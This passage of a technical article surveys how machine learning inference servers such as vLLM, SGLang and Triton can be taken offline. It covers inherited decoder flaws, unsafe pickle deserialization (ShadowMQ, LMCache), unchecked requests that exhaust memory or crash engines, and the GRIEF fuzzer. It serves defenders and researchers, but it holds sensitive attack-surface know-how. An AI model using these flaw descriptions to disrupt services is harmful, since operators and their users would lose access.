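# Software and hardware vulnerabilities that can take machine learning inference services offline

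## What an inference service depends on, and what counts as an outage

Inference means running a trained machine learning model on a user's request, for example to label a photograph or answer a question. It happens after training, which fits the model to data. Many companies offer inference as an online service. The main program in such a service is the inference server, which loads the model, receives requests, groups them and returns answers. Examples include vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA Triton.

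A model is mostly a large file of numbers, called weights, that other software and hardware must read to produce answers. A flaw in that software or hardware can stop the answers even if the file is intact. An attack that causes such a stoppage, so that legitimate users get answers too late or not at all, is called a denial of service. Its aim differs from that of an attack that steals data or takes over a machine, although the same flaw sometimes allows both kinds of attack.

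### The path of a request

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a receipt to a chatbot and asks for the total. The application (the website or phone app, and the code behind it) checks the user's account, then sends the photo and question to the inference server in a web request.

Inside the server, several separate processes divide the work. In vLLM, according to its *Architecture Overview*, an API server process takes the web request, cuts the text into tokens (the word fragments that the model works on) and loads the image. An engine core process schedules the request among the others and tracks the memory it needs. Worker processes, one for each GPU (the graphics processor on which most large models run), do the arithmetic. A model spread over four GPUs in one machine needs six processes by default: one API server, one engine core and four workers.

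Some of the code in those processes comes from libraries, which are ready-made packages from other projects. These libraries decode the photo and express the model's layers as operations that a GPU can carry out.

A worker uses the GPU through the GPU runtime, which on NVIDIA hardware is the CUDA runtime. It calls the runtime to reserve GPU memory and start computations. The runtime relies on the driver, the software that gives programs access to the GPU. One part of the driver, libcuda, is an ordinary library that the worker loads. The other part runs inside the kernel. The component list that NVIDIA ships with its Linux driver includes one kernel module that gives low-level access to the hardware and another that handles memory shared by the processor and the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility*, an application needs a driver compatible with the CUDA version its developers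 used, so it cannot use even a working GPU if the driver is incompatible.

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It allocates processor time and memory to processes, handles network traffic, and keeps containers (packaged programs) apart. But all ordinary containers on a machine share the same kernel.

Below the operating system, a server also runs a lot of firmware, which is software that controls a device from inside it. For example, NVIDIA GPUs from the Turing generation onward have a small extra processor called the GPU System Processor (GSP). According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, its firmware takes over initialisation and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the main processor.

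The last layer is the hardware. The main processor executes everything described so far except the GPU's work and firmware. The GPU does the model's arithmetic. GPU memory holds the weights and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each request in progress so that the server doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. The answer about the receipt then travels back up through the same layers.

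### Why the model inherits the weaknesses beneath it

*The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017), which describes practice at Google, calls a component a "critical dependency" if its malfunction causes a corresponding malfunction in the service. For a single copy of an inference service, nearly every layer on the receipt's path is a critical dependency. The server cannot compute without the runtime, the runtime cannot reach the GPU without the driver, and a kernel crash stops them all.

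Retraining does not help, because it changes the weights and the flaw is elsewhere. A faulty image decoder will still mishandle the same files whichever model runs behind it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) made this point about the frameworks of their day in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*.

Whether a service can keep running when a component fails depends partly on which process the component runs in. *Availability*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, separates hard dependencies, whose interruption directly interrupts the service, from soft ones, whose failure the application can compensate for. In vLLM's default layout, a single API server process both loads images and receives text. An image decoder bug that kills this process would also cut off users who send only text, so the decoder can be a hard dependency even for requests that don't need it.

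The failure statistics fit this picture, with some reservations. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, classified 705 failures that users of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen model families had reported on GitHub. Faults in the surrounding environment caused 45.7% of them, and users' configuration mistakes caused another 25.4%. The root causes were much the same in all three families, which come from different companies, as one would expect if the faults lie in the software they share. However, the sample is a poor guide to how often a working service goes down, because it includes failures during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and many reports from people who were struggling to install a model at all.

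*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 high-severity incidents in working services at Microsoft between April and June 2025. The inference engine accounted for about 60% of them and infrastructure for about 20%. A further 16% were classed as "model configuration", but roughly four fifths of those were caused by wrong or missing message headers. The data cover only one company's platform over three months, and the engineers assigned each incident a single cause even where several had contributed.

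### Measuring availability

Availability is the share of time in which a service answers correctly and soon enough to be useful. The usual estimate is

**Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)**

where MTBF is the mean running time between failures and MTTR is the mean time to repair after one. (Treynor and colleagues write MTTF for the running time.) In AWS's example a component fails every 150 days, or 3,600 hours, and takes one hour to recover. That gives 3,600 / 3,601, or 99.97%. If recovery takes ten hours instead, availability drops to 99.72%, exactly as it would if the component failed ten times as often and still recovered in an hour. How a service recovers therefore matters as much as how easily it breaks.

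Under AWS's rule, the availability of a service with hard dependencies is the product of its parts' availabilities, provided that the parts fail independently. A service that depends on ten layers, each available 99.99% of the time, is therefore available about 99.9% of the time. That is almost nine hours of downtime a year, compared with 52 minutes for a single layer.

An operator can also measure availability by requests instead of hours, dividing successful responses by valid requests. This is often more accurate for inference, at least if replies that arrive after the user has given up count as failures.

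### Five kinds of outage

In a **process crash**, part of the server stops running. A restart usually fixes this, but the restarted worker must reload the weights into GPU memory before it can answer requests, and the requests it was handling lose their KV cache. Crashes made up 61.1% of the failures that Yu and colleagues collected.

In a **hang**, the process is still running but makes no progress. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025), a study of bugs in libraries for large language models, counts unresponsive programs and endless loops as hangs. A hang can last longer than a crash because a health check that looks only for a running process will pass, so nothing triggers a restart. About 74% of Microsoft's incidents appeared as HTTP 500, the generic server error, which Ranganathan and colleagues interpret as evidence that monitoring had let requests through to engines that could not serve them.

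Hangs were only 2.7% of the GitHub failures, but in Microsoft's production data, timeouts were about 40% of engine failures and crashes were 12%. This is probably because a production service has already got past the installation errors common on GitHub, though a timeout is also a broader category than a hang, since a slow reply can cause one. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), which covers five engines including vLLM, found that over 35% of bugs had some symptom other than a crash, so monitoring only for crashes would miss many of them.

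In a **severe slowdown**, the service still runs but responds too late to be useful. Another failure is often the cause. Cao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LUMEN*, simulated a service with four replicas (running copies of the same service) and made one fail. Until the service recovered, the mean wait for the first token of an answer was 4.69 seconds, up from 1.16. Only 2.7% of the requests in that period had been running on the failed replica, and they waited about 26 seconds on average while another replica redid their work. The other requests were delayed because the three remaining replicas each had to take on a third more load. The simulation used a fixed load, and a service with more spare capacity would presumably slow down less.

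A service can **lose a GPU** to overheating, a driver reset or an uncorrectable memory error, which the memory's error-correcting code detects but cannot repair. Restarting the inference server may not bring the GPU back. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) classifies overheating and uncorrectable hardware errors as "device faults", which make the entire GPU unavailable until a full reset. Large models run on several GPUs at once, and Cao and colleagues point out that the failure of any one of them disables the whole replica.

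The **loss of a whole machine** takes down every GPU and replica on it at once. The cause may be a power fault, a planned reboot or a kernel panic, in which the kernel halts the system after an error it cannot recover from. If its firmware can still boot it, the machine then has to start, load its drivers and load the model before it can serve requests again.

### Exploited flaws, accidents and overload

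Someone who sees an error message cannot tell whether an attacker, a worn-out chip or a surge in demand caused it. The operator may not know at first either, and each cause has a different remedy.

Accidental faults are common enough to be the default explanation for an outage. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults in large deployments, cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% per month. Drawing on production traces, Cao and colleagues report an average of one failure every few hours in language-model serving jobs. An exploited flaw may cause the same crash or GPU reset, but with different timing. Wear and chance determine the mean time between accidental failures, whereas an attacker with a reliable trigger can use it again whenever the service comes back. In that case, replacing the hardware would waste money, and past failure rates would be little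 help in predicting the next week's failures.

Overload can take a service offline without any software flaw. In one of Microsoft's cases, a burst of traffic with unusually demanding generation settings overwhelmed the image-processing components and the model's containers, and users got errors and timeouts. The engineers capped pending work, limited the settings and added throttling for each client. A flood of requests that need heavy computation but that the software handles correctly is a problem of capacity and pricing, and more GPUs would ease it. It becomes a vulnerability when a software flaw makes it worse, for example when one small request makes the server reserve an enormous amount of memory. A missing limit on a setting could reasonably count as either, and the Microsoft case is borderline.

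### What an attacker can reach

Most people outside the operator's company can only send requests. They control the text, images and any settings the service exposes, so they can directly affect the application, the inference server and the libraries that read their input. They can affect the driver or the GPU only through what those programs do with a request.

A **tenant** is a customer or user who shares a machine or GPU with others and can run code on it. Tenants can call the kernel and the GPU driver directly, so they have many more ways to cause an outage. An intruder who has broken into a neighbouring container has much the same access. An operator that doesn't share its machines has no outside tenants, but it can still have intruders.

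The remaining group can reach the **management network**, through which administrators switch servers on and off and update their firmware remotely. Few people should have this access. Anyone who has it works below the operating system, where the kernel's protections do not apply.

Defenders use two public systems to discuss particular flaws. A CVE identifies one known vulnerability, and the CVE Program's *About CVE* describes a catalogue with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) classes scores of 9.0 and above as critical in *Vulnerability Metrics*.

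*Prioritizing patching*, a guide from the security company Sophos, lists the four attack vectors that CVSS version 4 uses to record access: network, adjacent, local and physical. They match the groups above only roughly. A flaw that anyone with a chatbot account can reach and one that only people on the management network can reach can both be labelled "network", so a defender still has to work out who can send the traffic.

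## Flaws inherited from libraries and copied code

The developers of an inference server write only part of the code that runs inside it. Most of the rest comes from **linking**, in which the developers name a library as a dependency, such as one that decodes images, and the server loads a particular version of it. Developers also **copy** code, pasting a file or function from another project and then editing it. Both methods bring in any flaws the code contains. When the original author fixes a flaw, everyone who links to the library can get the fix through an ordinary update, but a copy stays unfixed until someone changes it by hand.

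### Early evidence from TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch

In 2017, Xiao and colleagues looked for linked flaws in three deep learning frameworks: TensorFlow 1.2.1, Caffe 1.0, and a version of Torch7 combined with OpenCV, an open-source library for reading and processing images and video. A framework supplies ready-made neural network layers, so a developer can build a model without writing the matrix arithmetic or the code that reads image files.

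| Framework | Lines of code | Dependencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TensorFlow | over 887,000 | 97 Python modules |
| Caffe | over 127,000 | 137 shared libraries |
| Torch | over 590,000 | 48 Lua modules |

Caffe had the least code of its own and the longest list of dependencies, though the dependency counts are only roughly comparable because some are of Python modules and others are of shared libraries. Caffe passed images directly to outside libraries such as OpenCV, and developers who built on it often did not see those lower layers.

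The team found dozens of flaws and listed 15 that had CVE numbers. They labelled eight "crash" and four "DOS", for denial of service. The other three were memory or integer overflows, which can also crash a program. All 15 were in dependencies. Eleven were in OpenCV, so flaws in that one library could bring down applications built on either Caffe or Torch. The list depends on where the team searched, so it is weak evidence about what share of all flaws is in dependencies.

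One of the 15 was in NumPy, the library that most Python programs use to handle arrays of numbers. NumPy has a function that pads an array by adding elements in a loop until the array reaches a required length. The loop's condition used a variable that depended on the array's size. An empty array, which the developers had not expected, made this variable negative, and the loop never ended. Xiao and colleagues showed that specially made sound files could trigger this bug in Urban Sound Classification, a sample TensorFlow application that labels city noises, and make it hang.

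The neural network plays no part in this failure because it never receives the sound. The hang keeps the processor busy but corrupts no memory and produces no error message, so a simple health check would miss it. A restart would clear it, but whoever sent the file could send it again. A time limit on preparing each input would contain the damage even before anyone found the bug.

An application that takes its input only from a built-in camera or microphone is harder to attack with malformed data, because a stranger cannot simply upload a file. Xiao and colleagues argue that this reduces the risk but does not remove it. An attacker might tamper with the sensor. If the sensor sends its data to a model in the cloud, an attacker could also work out the communication protocol and send malformed data directly to the server.

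They also explain why fuzzing, a standard method of finding such bugs, suits neural networks poorly. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for failures. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the inputs that make the program execute new code and alters those further. This works well on a file decoder, where each unusual feature of the format has its own branch of code. In an image classifier, almost every image passes through the same layers in the same order, so the fuzzer cannot tell which inputs are more promising and can easily miss a bug as simple as a division by zero that occurs only for certain numbers.

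That objection applies to the model's arithmetic, not to the libraries around it. The team itself relied heavily on fuzzing, and 14 of its 15 CVEs were in packages that read images or sound. Its list may therefore understate the flaws in software that fuzzers explore badly.

A later and much larger count, by Lai, Chen and colleagues in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (2024), came to 3,049 vulnerabilities in five projects up to January 2023: 2,154 in TensorFlow, 563 in OpenCV, 217 in PyTorch, 70 in Caffe and 45 in Keras. The team combined official CVE records with a search of accepted code changes for words such as "crash" and "overflow", then reviewed the results by hand. By then, TensorFlow had grown to almost three million lines of C, C++ and Python.

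The differences between projects are hard to interpret. PyTorch had about two thirds as much code as TensorFlow but a tenth as many recorded vulnerabilities. TensorFlow was the only one of the five that published official security advisories, so part of the gap is probably due to record-keeping. The keyword search also picked up many bugs that developers fixed as routine crashes and that may never have been exploitable. Lai and colleagues found only 443 official CVEs, which matters more to a defender because most of the flaws in their collection had no public identifier for an operator to look up.

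### Media decoders in current inference servers

Decoders remain a weak point because they must interpret complicated files from strangers and many are written in C or C++, which don't automatically stop a program from writing data outside the memory set aside for it. In one of the 2017 OpenCV flaws, the decoder reserved a fixed space for an image's colour table, then copied in as many bytes as the file declared. Xiao and colleagues exploited this flaw with a malformed image to take control of a sample Caffe program.

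Nine years later, vLLM inherited a very similar problem through two layers of other people's software. Some models that run on vLLM accept video, which vLLM passes to OpenCV. According to Kodem's *CVE-2026-22778*, OpenCV then decodes the video with its own bundled copy of FFmpeg, a widely used media library. FFmpeg includes a decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that some video files use for their frames. In FFmpeg versions before 8.0, a malformed file could make this decoder write past the end of its memory, which might crash the program or let an attacker run code. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), the public record of the flaw, dates from 9 September 2025.

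The corresponding vLLM flaw became public on 2 February 2026, almost five months later, in MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). It combines the FFmpeg bug with a mistake in vLLM itself. When a user sent an invalid image, vLLM returned the image library's error message, which contained a memory address. Operating systems place a program's memory at random addresses so that an attacker who can corrupt some of it won't know which addresses to target. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* estimates that the leaked address cut the guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight.

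An attacker needs a well-aimed write to run code, but even a badly aimed one can crash the process, so the leak matters little to someone who only wants an outage. An operator who hid the error messages but kept the old decoder would have made a takeover much harder but done nothing to prevent crashes.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* confirms that the vLLM flaw depends on the FFmpeg flaw, and scores the vLLM flaw 9.8 out of 10, with a high impact on availability. An attacker can send a request without logging in that contains a link to a video, which the server then fetches and decodes. Red Hat found no workaround that met its standards for ease and stability, so the fix is to upgrade to vLLM 0.14.1 or later. A service that runs only text models presumably never calls the decoder, although it may have the same library installed.

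FFmpeg's developers had to fix the decoder, OpenCV's had to bundle the new version, and each operator then had to install it, even though linking is supposed to make such fixes easy to distribute. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) listed a fixed FFmpeg package for Ubuntu 24.04 that October. For 22.04 and two earlier releases, Ubuntu's maintainers had decided against a fix because adapting it to the older code would have been "too intrusive". Even a fixed Ubuntu package would not protect a server whose copy of OpenCV includes its own FFmpeg, since the server never loads the system's version.

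NVIDIA's nvJPEG, which decodes JPEG images on the GPU, had a milder flaw. Certain image dimensions could make it write outside its allotted GPU memory, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-23275* (2025) lists denial of service and information disclosure as possible results. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 13.0 of the CUDA Toolkit, its package of GPU programming tools and libraries. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23275* (2025) gives a severity score of only 4.2, on the assumption that the attacker already has an account on the machine, the attack is difficult and the effect on availability is low.

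That assumption suits a workstation better than an inference service. If a service passes users' uploads to nvJPEG without checking them, strangers control the image dimensions. The public record describes no such remote attack, so this doesn't show that the score is wrong, but it does give operators a reason to check how images reach the library. Operators who install CUDA from their Linux distribution should also check the version. In November 2025, Debian's *CVE-2025-23275* still listed the toolkits in three Debian releases as vulnerable.

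### ShadowMQ, a flaw that spread by copying

In November 2025 Oligo Security, a company that sells software for detecting attacks, described a flaw it had found in inference software from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and several open-source projects. It named the pattern ShadowMQ.

The processes in an inference server constantly exchange data, sometimes across machines. Many servers do this with ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs. A message travels as a string of bytes, which the receiving program has to turn back into Python objects, a step called deserialization. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle. Pickled data can include instructions to call functions, which Python carries out as it loads the data. This is safe as long as a program loads only data that it or a trusted partner wrote.

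The Python version of ZeroMQ has a convenience function that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. Oligo's researchers first noticed the function in use in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, on a network connection that required no password or key, so anyone who could connect could run code on the server. They then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project, had the flaw too.

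Some of these flaws spread through copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence for a single origin is weaker. The Hacker News (2025) traces the root cause to Meta's code, but the borrowing that Oligo documents in detail starts with vLLM. Oligo doesn't show which file, if any, TensorRT-LLM's developers copied. Two teams could also have made the same mistake independently, since both had access to the same convenience function and, as Oligo points out, documentation rarely warns about its risks. Oligo adds that code-writing tools such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples, including insecure ones, though it offers no measurements.

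Whether a flaw was copied or introduced independently affects where a defender should look. A search for files copied from vLLM would find SGLang's flaw but miss the same mistake in code written from scratch.

### Why a dependency scanner misses copied code

A dependency scanner reads the list of a program's packages and their versions, and checks each one against a database of known vulnerabilities. This works fairly well for linked code. If NumPy 1.13 has a known flaw, the scanner can flag every application that lists that version.

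Copied code is not listed as a separate component, so a vulnerability lookup can miss flaws in it. When Oligo reported the flaw in vLLM, the CVE Program assigned it the identifier CVE-2025-30165, with vLLM as the affected product. SGLang contained the same unsafe lines, but searching for SGLang's vulnerabilities would not return that CVE. Updating vLLM also does not fix SGLang, whose maintainers have to learn of the problem, recognise that their code is affected and write a separate fix.

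OpenCV bundles FFmpeg, a recognisable library with its own version number, but a scanner that reads only the names of installed packages will detect OpenCV and miss FFmpeg. A software inventory that lists bundled components would include FFmpeg but not a pasted function, which no inventory records as a component.

To find copied flaws, defenders have to examine the code or watch it run. They can search for places where a program unpickles data from a network connection, regardless of the project's name. Oligo's product does something similar on running servers, so the company has a commercial reason to stress what ordinary scanners miss, but its explanation of why they miss it is sound.

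### Which of the fixes were complete

By the time Oligo published its findings, the projects had responded in quite different ways.

| Project | Response | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data (October 2024) | No known remainder |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without this flaw the default (May 2025) | The flaw in the old engine |
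| TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that each message comes from a holder of a secret key (May 2025) | Risk from anyone who obtains the key |
| Max Server | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, another data format (June 2025) | No known remainder |
| SGLang | Made partial fixes | Part of the flaw |
| Sarathi-Serve | Made no fix | The whole flaw |

The Llama Stack and Max Server fixes are the most convincing because they removed the ability to execute messages. NVIDIA's key check blocks senders who don't have the key but seems to leave pickle in use behind it. This is a reasonable defence as long as the key stays secret, but an intruder who has taken over one worker might well find the key there. vLLM's change protects new installations, but BeyondMachines, a security news site, describes the flaw as not completely fixed because operators who kept the old engine remained vulnerable.

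Fixing one unsafe connection also did not stop developers from adding others. vLLM can use Mooncake, a system for moving data between machines, and OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025) describes a pickle flaw in that feature from March 2025. Six weeks later, OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025) reported another in the same feature, with the maximum severity score of 10.

Similar flaws kept appearing after ShadowMQ became public. In 2026, Orca Security reported two more that let strangers run code on SGLang servers, and SGLang's maintainers had neither responded nor released a patch when the report came out. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) described another, in a backup feature. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) described one in April in the message-handling server of KTransformers, a smaller inference project, and CIRCL's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) described a very similar one there in July.

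Many of these flaws are in features that spread work over several machines. In disaggregated serving, for example, one group of machines reads the prompts and another generates the answers. This can make better use of the GPUs, but the groups have to exchange messages. Orca found one of the SGLang flaws in this feature. Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) describes a pickle flaw in the same feature of LightLLM, which used a different messaging system. LMDeploy had one there too until version 0.16.0. It checked that each message was of the expected type, but VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that the check ran only after the message was unpickled, by which time any harmful code had already run.

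None of these records shows that one project copied from another. At least some of the flaws more likely arose because developers assumed the connections between their own machines were private and didn't need securing. Whether those connections are private depends on the network. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. That total covers all software that uses ZeroMQ, so it isn't a count of vulnerable servers.

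### From running code to stopping the service

Oligo presents ShadowMQ mainly as a way to steal data and hijack GPUs, but it can also take a service offline. An attacker's code runs with all the permissions of the inference server process, so it can end the process, fill the GPU's memory, or delete the model's weights if the process has permission to change the files. This is why such flaws normally get a "high" CVSS rating for impact on availability as well as on confidentiality and integrity.

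An attacker may cause an outage without intending to. Oligo mentions intruders who mine cryptocurrency on other people's GPUs. Mining on an inference server takes GPU time from the model, and users would notice slow answers long before anyone announced an attack.

Recovery also takes longer after an intruder has run code than after a crash. When a malformed sound file hangs a classifier, the operator can restart the process and block the file. After an intrusion, a restart may bring back whatever the intruder left behind, so a careful operator would rebuild the machine from clean copies of the software and replace any passwords and keys it held.

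### The LMCache flaw of October 2026

LMCache is open-source software that stores and shares the KV cache so that servers such as vLLM can reuse earlier computations. On 7 October 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed that LMCache had a ShadowMQ-type flaw, CVE-2026-105192. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the flaw first appeared in version 0.3.9, released in October 2025. Oligo's report came out a month later, but the flaw remained in LMCache releases for another eleven months.

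One vulnerability affects LMCache's multiprocess mode, in which the cache runs as a separate server and the model's workers connect to it through ZeroMQ. The connection had no authentication. One type of message contained pickled data, and the server unpickled it while still reading the message, before checking the message's type. LMDeploy's developers misplaced their check in much the same way.

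JFrog scored the flaw 9.8, but that score applies only to servers that other machines can reach. By default, the LMCache server accepts connections only from its own machine. Operators who want several machines to share a cache have to change that setting. LMCache's example for Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, opened the server to every network it was connected to. Operators tend to start from a project's examples, so the default probably protected fewer of them than it appears to. The official container images also ran LMCache as root, the account with full administrative rights. Root access inside a container does not automatically give an intruder control of the whole machine, but it gives them a better starting point.

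No fix was available on the day of disclosure. JFrog advised operators to keep the server off routable addresses or confine it to a trusted network. The Hacker News notes that a firewall only reduces the risk, because any machine it lets through can still run code on the server.

LMCache's developers have since fixed the flaw in version 0.5.6. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), published on 16 October, they replaced pickle on the connection with a MessagePack format that accepts only listed types of data. They also restricted the example deployments to the local machine and stopped running the containers as root. Because the message format has changed, operators will presumably have to upgrade the cache server and its workers together, which may require a short planned interruption.

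An attacker may have used the flaw to get into a server before it was upgraded. JFrog's advisory gave operators no way to check for this, so those who had exposed a server must decide for themselves whether to rebuild it.

Attackers can also disrupt LMCache without running any code. vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists four more flaws from the same day in versions up to 0.5.5. One lets anyone who can reach the management service delete cached data or change tenants' quotas so that the server discards other tenants' data. The model could still answer, but the servers would have to redo the lost work, and under heavy load the delay might amount to an outage. Another lets an attacker remove running instances from the coordinator, the component that keeps track of them. OffSeq's notice covers only CVE-2026-105192, so version 0.5.6 may not fix all four of these flaws.

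vLLM had its own bug in the code that connects it to LMCache, which its developers fixed in September 2026. A single malformed request could crash the engine. The bug does not allow an attacker to run code, and its score is only 6.5. For availability, though, the scores may give the wrong order of priority. On a well-configured network few people can reach the LMCache server, while the vLLM bug may be open to anyone who can send the model a request.

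## Requests that crash or stall an inference server

A single request can take down an inference server even if every library beneath it works properly. The server's own code interprets the request, reserves memory for it and schedules it alongside other requests, and a mistake in any of those steps can stop the service for everyone. NVIDIA disclosed several such mistakes in Triton during 2026, and anyone who could reach the server could exploit most of them without logging in.

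### Missing checks in Triton and vLLM

When a program meets data it cannot process, it usually raises an exception, which signals another part of the program to handle the problem. If no part does, the program crashes. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server EVBufferToJson Uncaught Exception Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes such a flaw in a Triton function that, judging by its name, converts incoming bytes to JSON. The function did not properly check user input, so a stranger could cause an exception that nothing caught. Two researchers reported the flaw to NVIDIA in September 2025, and the advisory appeared in February 2026.

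The fix for a bug like this can be very small, since the server only has to catch the exception, return an error to that user and keep running. Finding every place that needs the fix is harder. In July, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-47480* (2026) listed another uncaught exception in Triton. vLLM has had them too. OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026) describes a tiny image with ambiguous dimensions that crashed the engine when it was running one family of vision models. NixOS, a Linux distribution that tracks flaws in the software it packages, lists a vLLM bug that text alone could trigger. If a prompt contained text that matched vLLM's internal markers for images, vLLM looked for image data that didn't exist, and the resulting error could end the worker process.

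Other flaws exhaust the machine's memory, and the operating system then typically kills the server. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24146* (2026) attributes one Triton crash to weak input checking combined with a large number of outputs, the arrays of results that a model returns. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051883* (2026) classes the flaw as uncontrolled memory allocation, so the missing check was probably a cap on the number of outputs. vLLM lacked a similar cap until version 0.19.0. Its users can request several alternative answers to one prompt, and according to NixOS the server set no maximum. It copied the request once for each answer before passing it to the scheduler, so a single request could block the API server and then crash it.

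Compressed data can have the same effect. A small file may become much larger when unpacked, and a server that checks only the size of the upload will accept it and then run out of memory. NVIDIA describes one such flaw in Triton in MITRE's *CVE-2026-24264* (2026) but gives no figures. Corgea's *vLLM* gives figures for a similar flaw in vLLM's speech transcription feature. By default, vLLM limited uploads to 25 MB but did not limit the size of the decoded audio, so a 25 MB file could expand to about 14.9 GB, roughly 600 times its original size.

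NVIDIA gave less detail about a flaw it disclosed in August. MITRE's *CVE-2026-47628* (2026) describes it only as an allocation of resources without limits, so operators have to guess which resource to restrict. A month earlier, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47482* (2026) had described memory that Triton failed to release after use. Limiting the size of each request would not stop this leak, because small requests add up. Regular restarts would clear the memory before the server ran out, at least if the attacker were slow.

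In October, vLLM's developers fixed CVE-2026-116177, a flaw that can be exploited without logging in. Pillow, a common Python library for reading images, has a setting that limits the number of pixels it accepts, as a safeguard. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reports that vLLM's code for the Nemotron-VL models changed this setting for the whole program, and requests that passed through this code could then use unlimited memory. The flaw affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x, and version 0.25.0 fixes it.

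None of the Triton flaws in this table requires a login either.

| Triton flaw | Missing check | Public since (2026) | Last affected version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncaught exception in EVBufferToJson | Whether the user's data is valid | 4 February | Not stated |
| CVE-2026-24146 | Probably the number of outputs | 7 April | Not stated |
| CVE-2026-24264 | Probably the size of data after unpacking | 1 July | 26.03 |
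| CVE-2026-47480 | Not stated | 14 July | 26.04 |
| CVE-2026-47628 | A limit on some resource | 18 August | 26.05 |

NVIDIA has issued updates for the February and April flaws, though Zero Day Initiative and INCIBE don't name the fixed versions. A newer notice, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026), covers flaws that NVIDIA disclosed on 8 September and that affect versions up to 26.06.

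Triton's version numbers give the year and month of release. An operator who waited for each notice from July onwards, and then installed the oldest version it didn't list as affected, would have upgraded four times in ten weeks. One who installed every monthly release promptly would presumably have had most of the fixes before the flaws became public. In the records for the July and August memory flaws, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, judged that attackers could automate both attacks, but when the records appeared it had no evidence that anyone had used them.

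### GRIEF, a fuzzer for valid requests

Every flaw described so far, except possibly the leak, involves a missing check on a single request. Other flaws depend on timing. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051885* (2026) describes one of the Triton flaws in NVIDIA's March bulletin as a race condition, in which two operations use the same resource at once without proper coordination. A test that sends one request at a time is unlikely to find such a bug.

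*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer for finding such bugs in inference servers. GRIEF alters a timed sequence of actions by several clients, called a trace, whereas a conventional fuzzer alters the contents of one input. The actions include sending a request, cancelling it and disconnecting. Each request is valid on its own and uses only documented features.

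GRIEF runs a trace against a live server, then changes it by shifting the timing so that different requests overlap, adding or removing events, or joining parts of two traces. Some joins are deliberate. For example, GRIEF may take a trace that fills the KV cache and follow it with a burst of heavy requests from another trace, since servers often make mistakes when they reuse or discard cached data under load. It keeps the traces that produce odd behaviour or put the server under unusual pressure, and alters those further. It uses response times, memory use and cache events as feedback, which avoids the difficulty Xiao and colleagues described in using coverage-guided fuzzers on neural networks.

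A slow reply or a changed answer can occur without a bug. Servers are noisy, and when a language model gives two possible next words almost equal probability, a tiny numerical difference can change the rest of the answer. GRIEF therefore replays each suspicious trace under controlled conditions with the same prompts. If the output differs, it finds the first token that changed and compares the probabilities the model gave to the old and new tokens in the replay. It dismisses near-ties and reports large gaps. This rule probably discards some real bugs, but it spares developers many false alarms.

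The team ran GRIEF for eight hours on vLLM and eight on SGLang, using a very small model with half a billion parameters so that it could try many traces quickly. It reports 15 potential vulnerabilities. Developers have confirmed ten of them, and two have CVE numbers. The paper's own summary table lists only 13:

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupted or mixed-up state | 5 | 2 | 7 of 7 |
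| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |

The confirmed cases in the table add up to ten, so if both totals are right, the two missing vulnerabilities must be unconfirmed. The evidence is stronger for corrupted state than for outages. In the corrupted cases, one user's request disturbed the cached data behind another's, and the server returned a fluent but wrong answer. For one maths problem with the answer 87, it returned 63 in all ten trials. A wrong answer counts as an availability failure, but no ordinary health check would detect it. At least one of the two CVEs is for a bug of this type, which leaves at most one for a slowdown or a crash.

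Finding this many bugs in sixteen hours suggests that developers had done little testing of this sort. It is weaker evidence about large commercial services, which may run modified software across many GPUs. The versions tested, vLLM 0.18.0 and 0.19.0 and SGLang 0.5.10, are also now several releases old.

### How one client stalled vLLM

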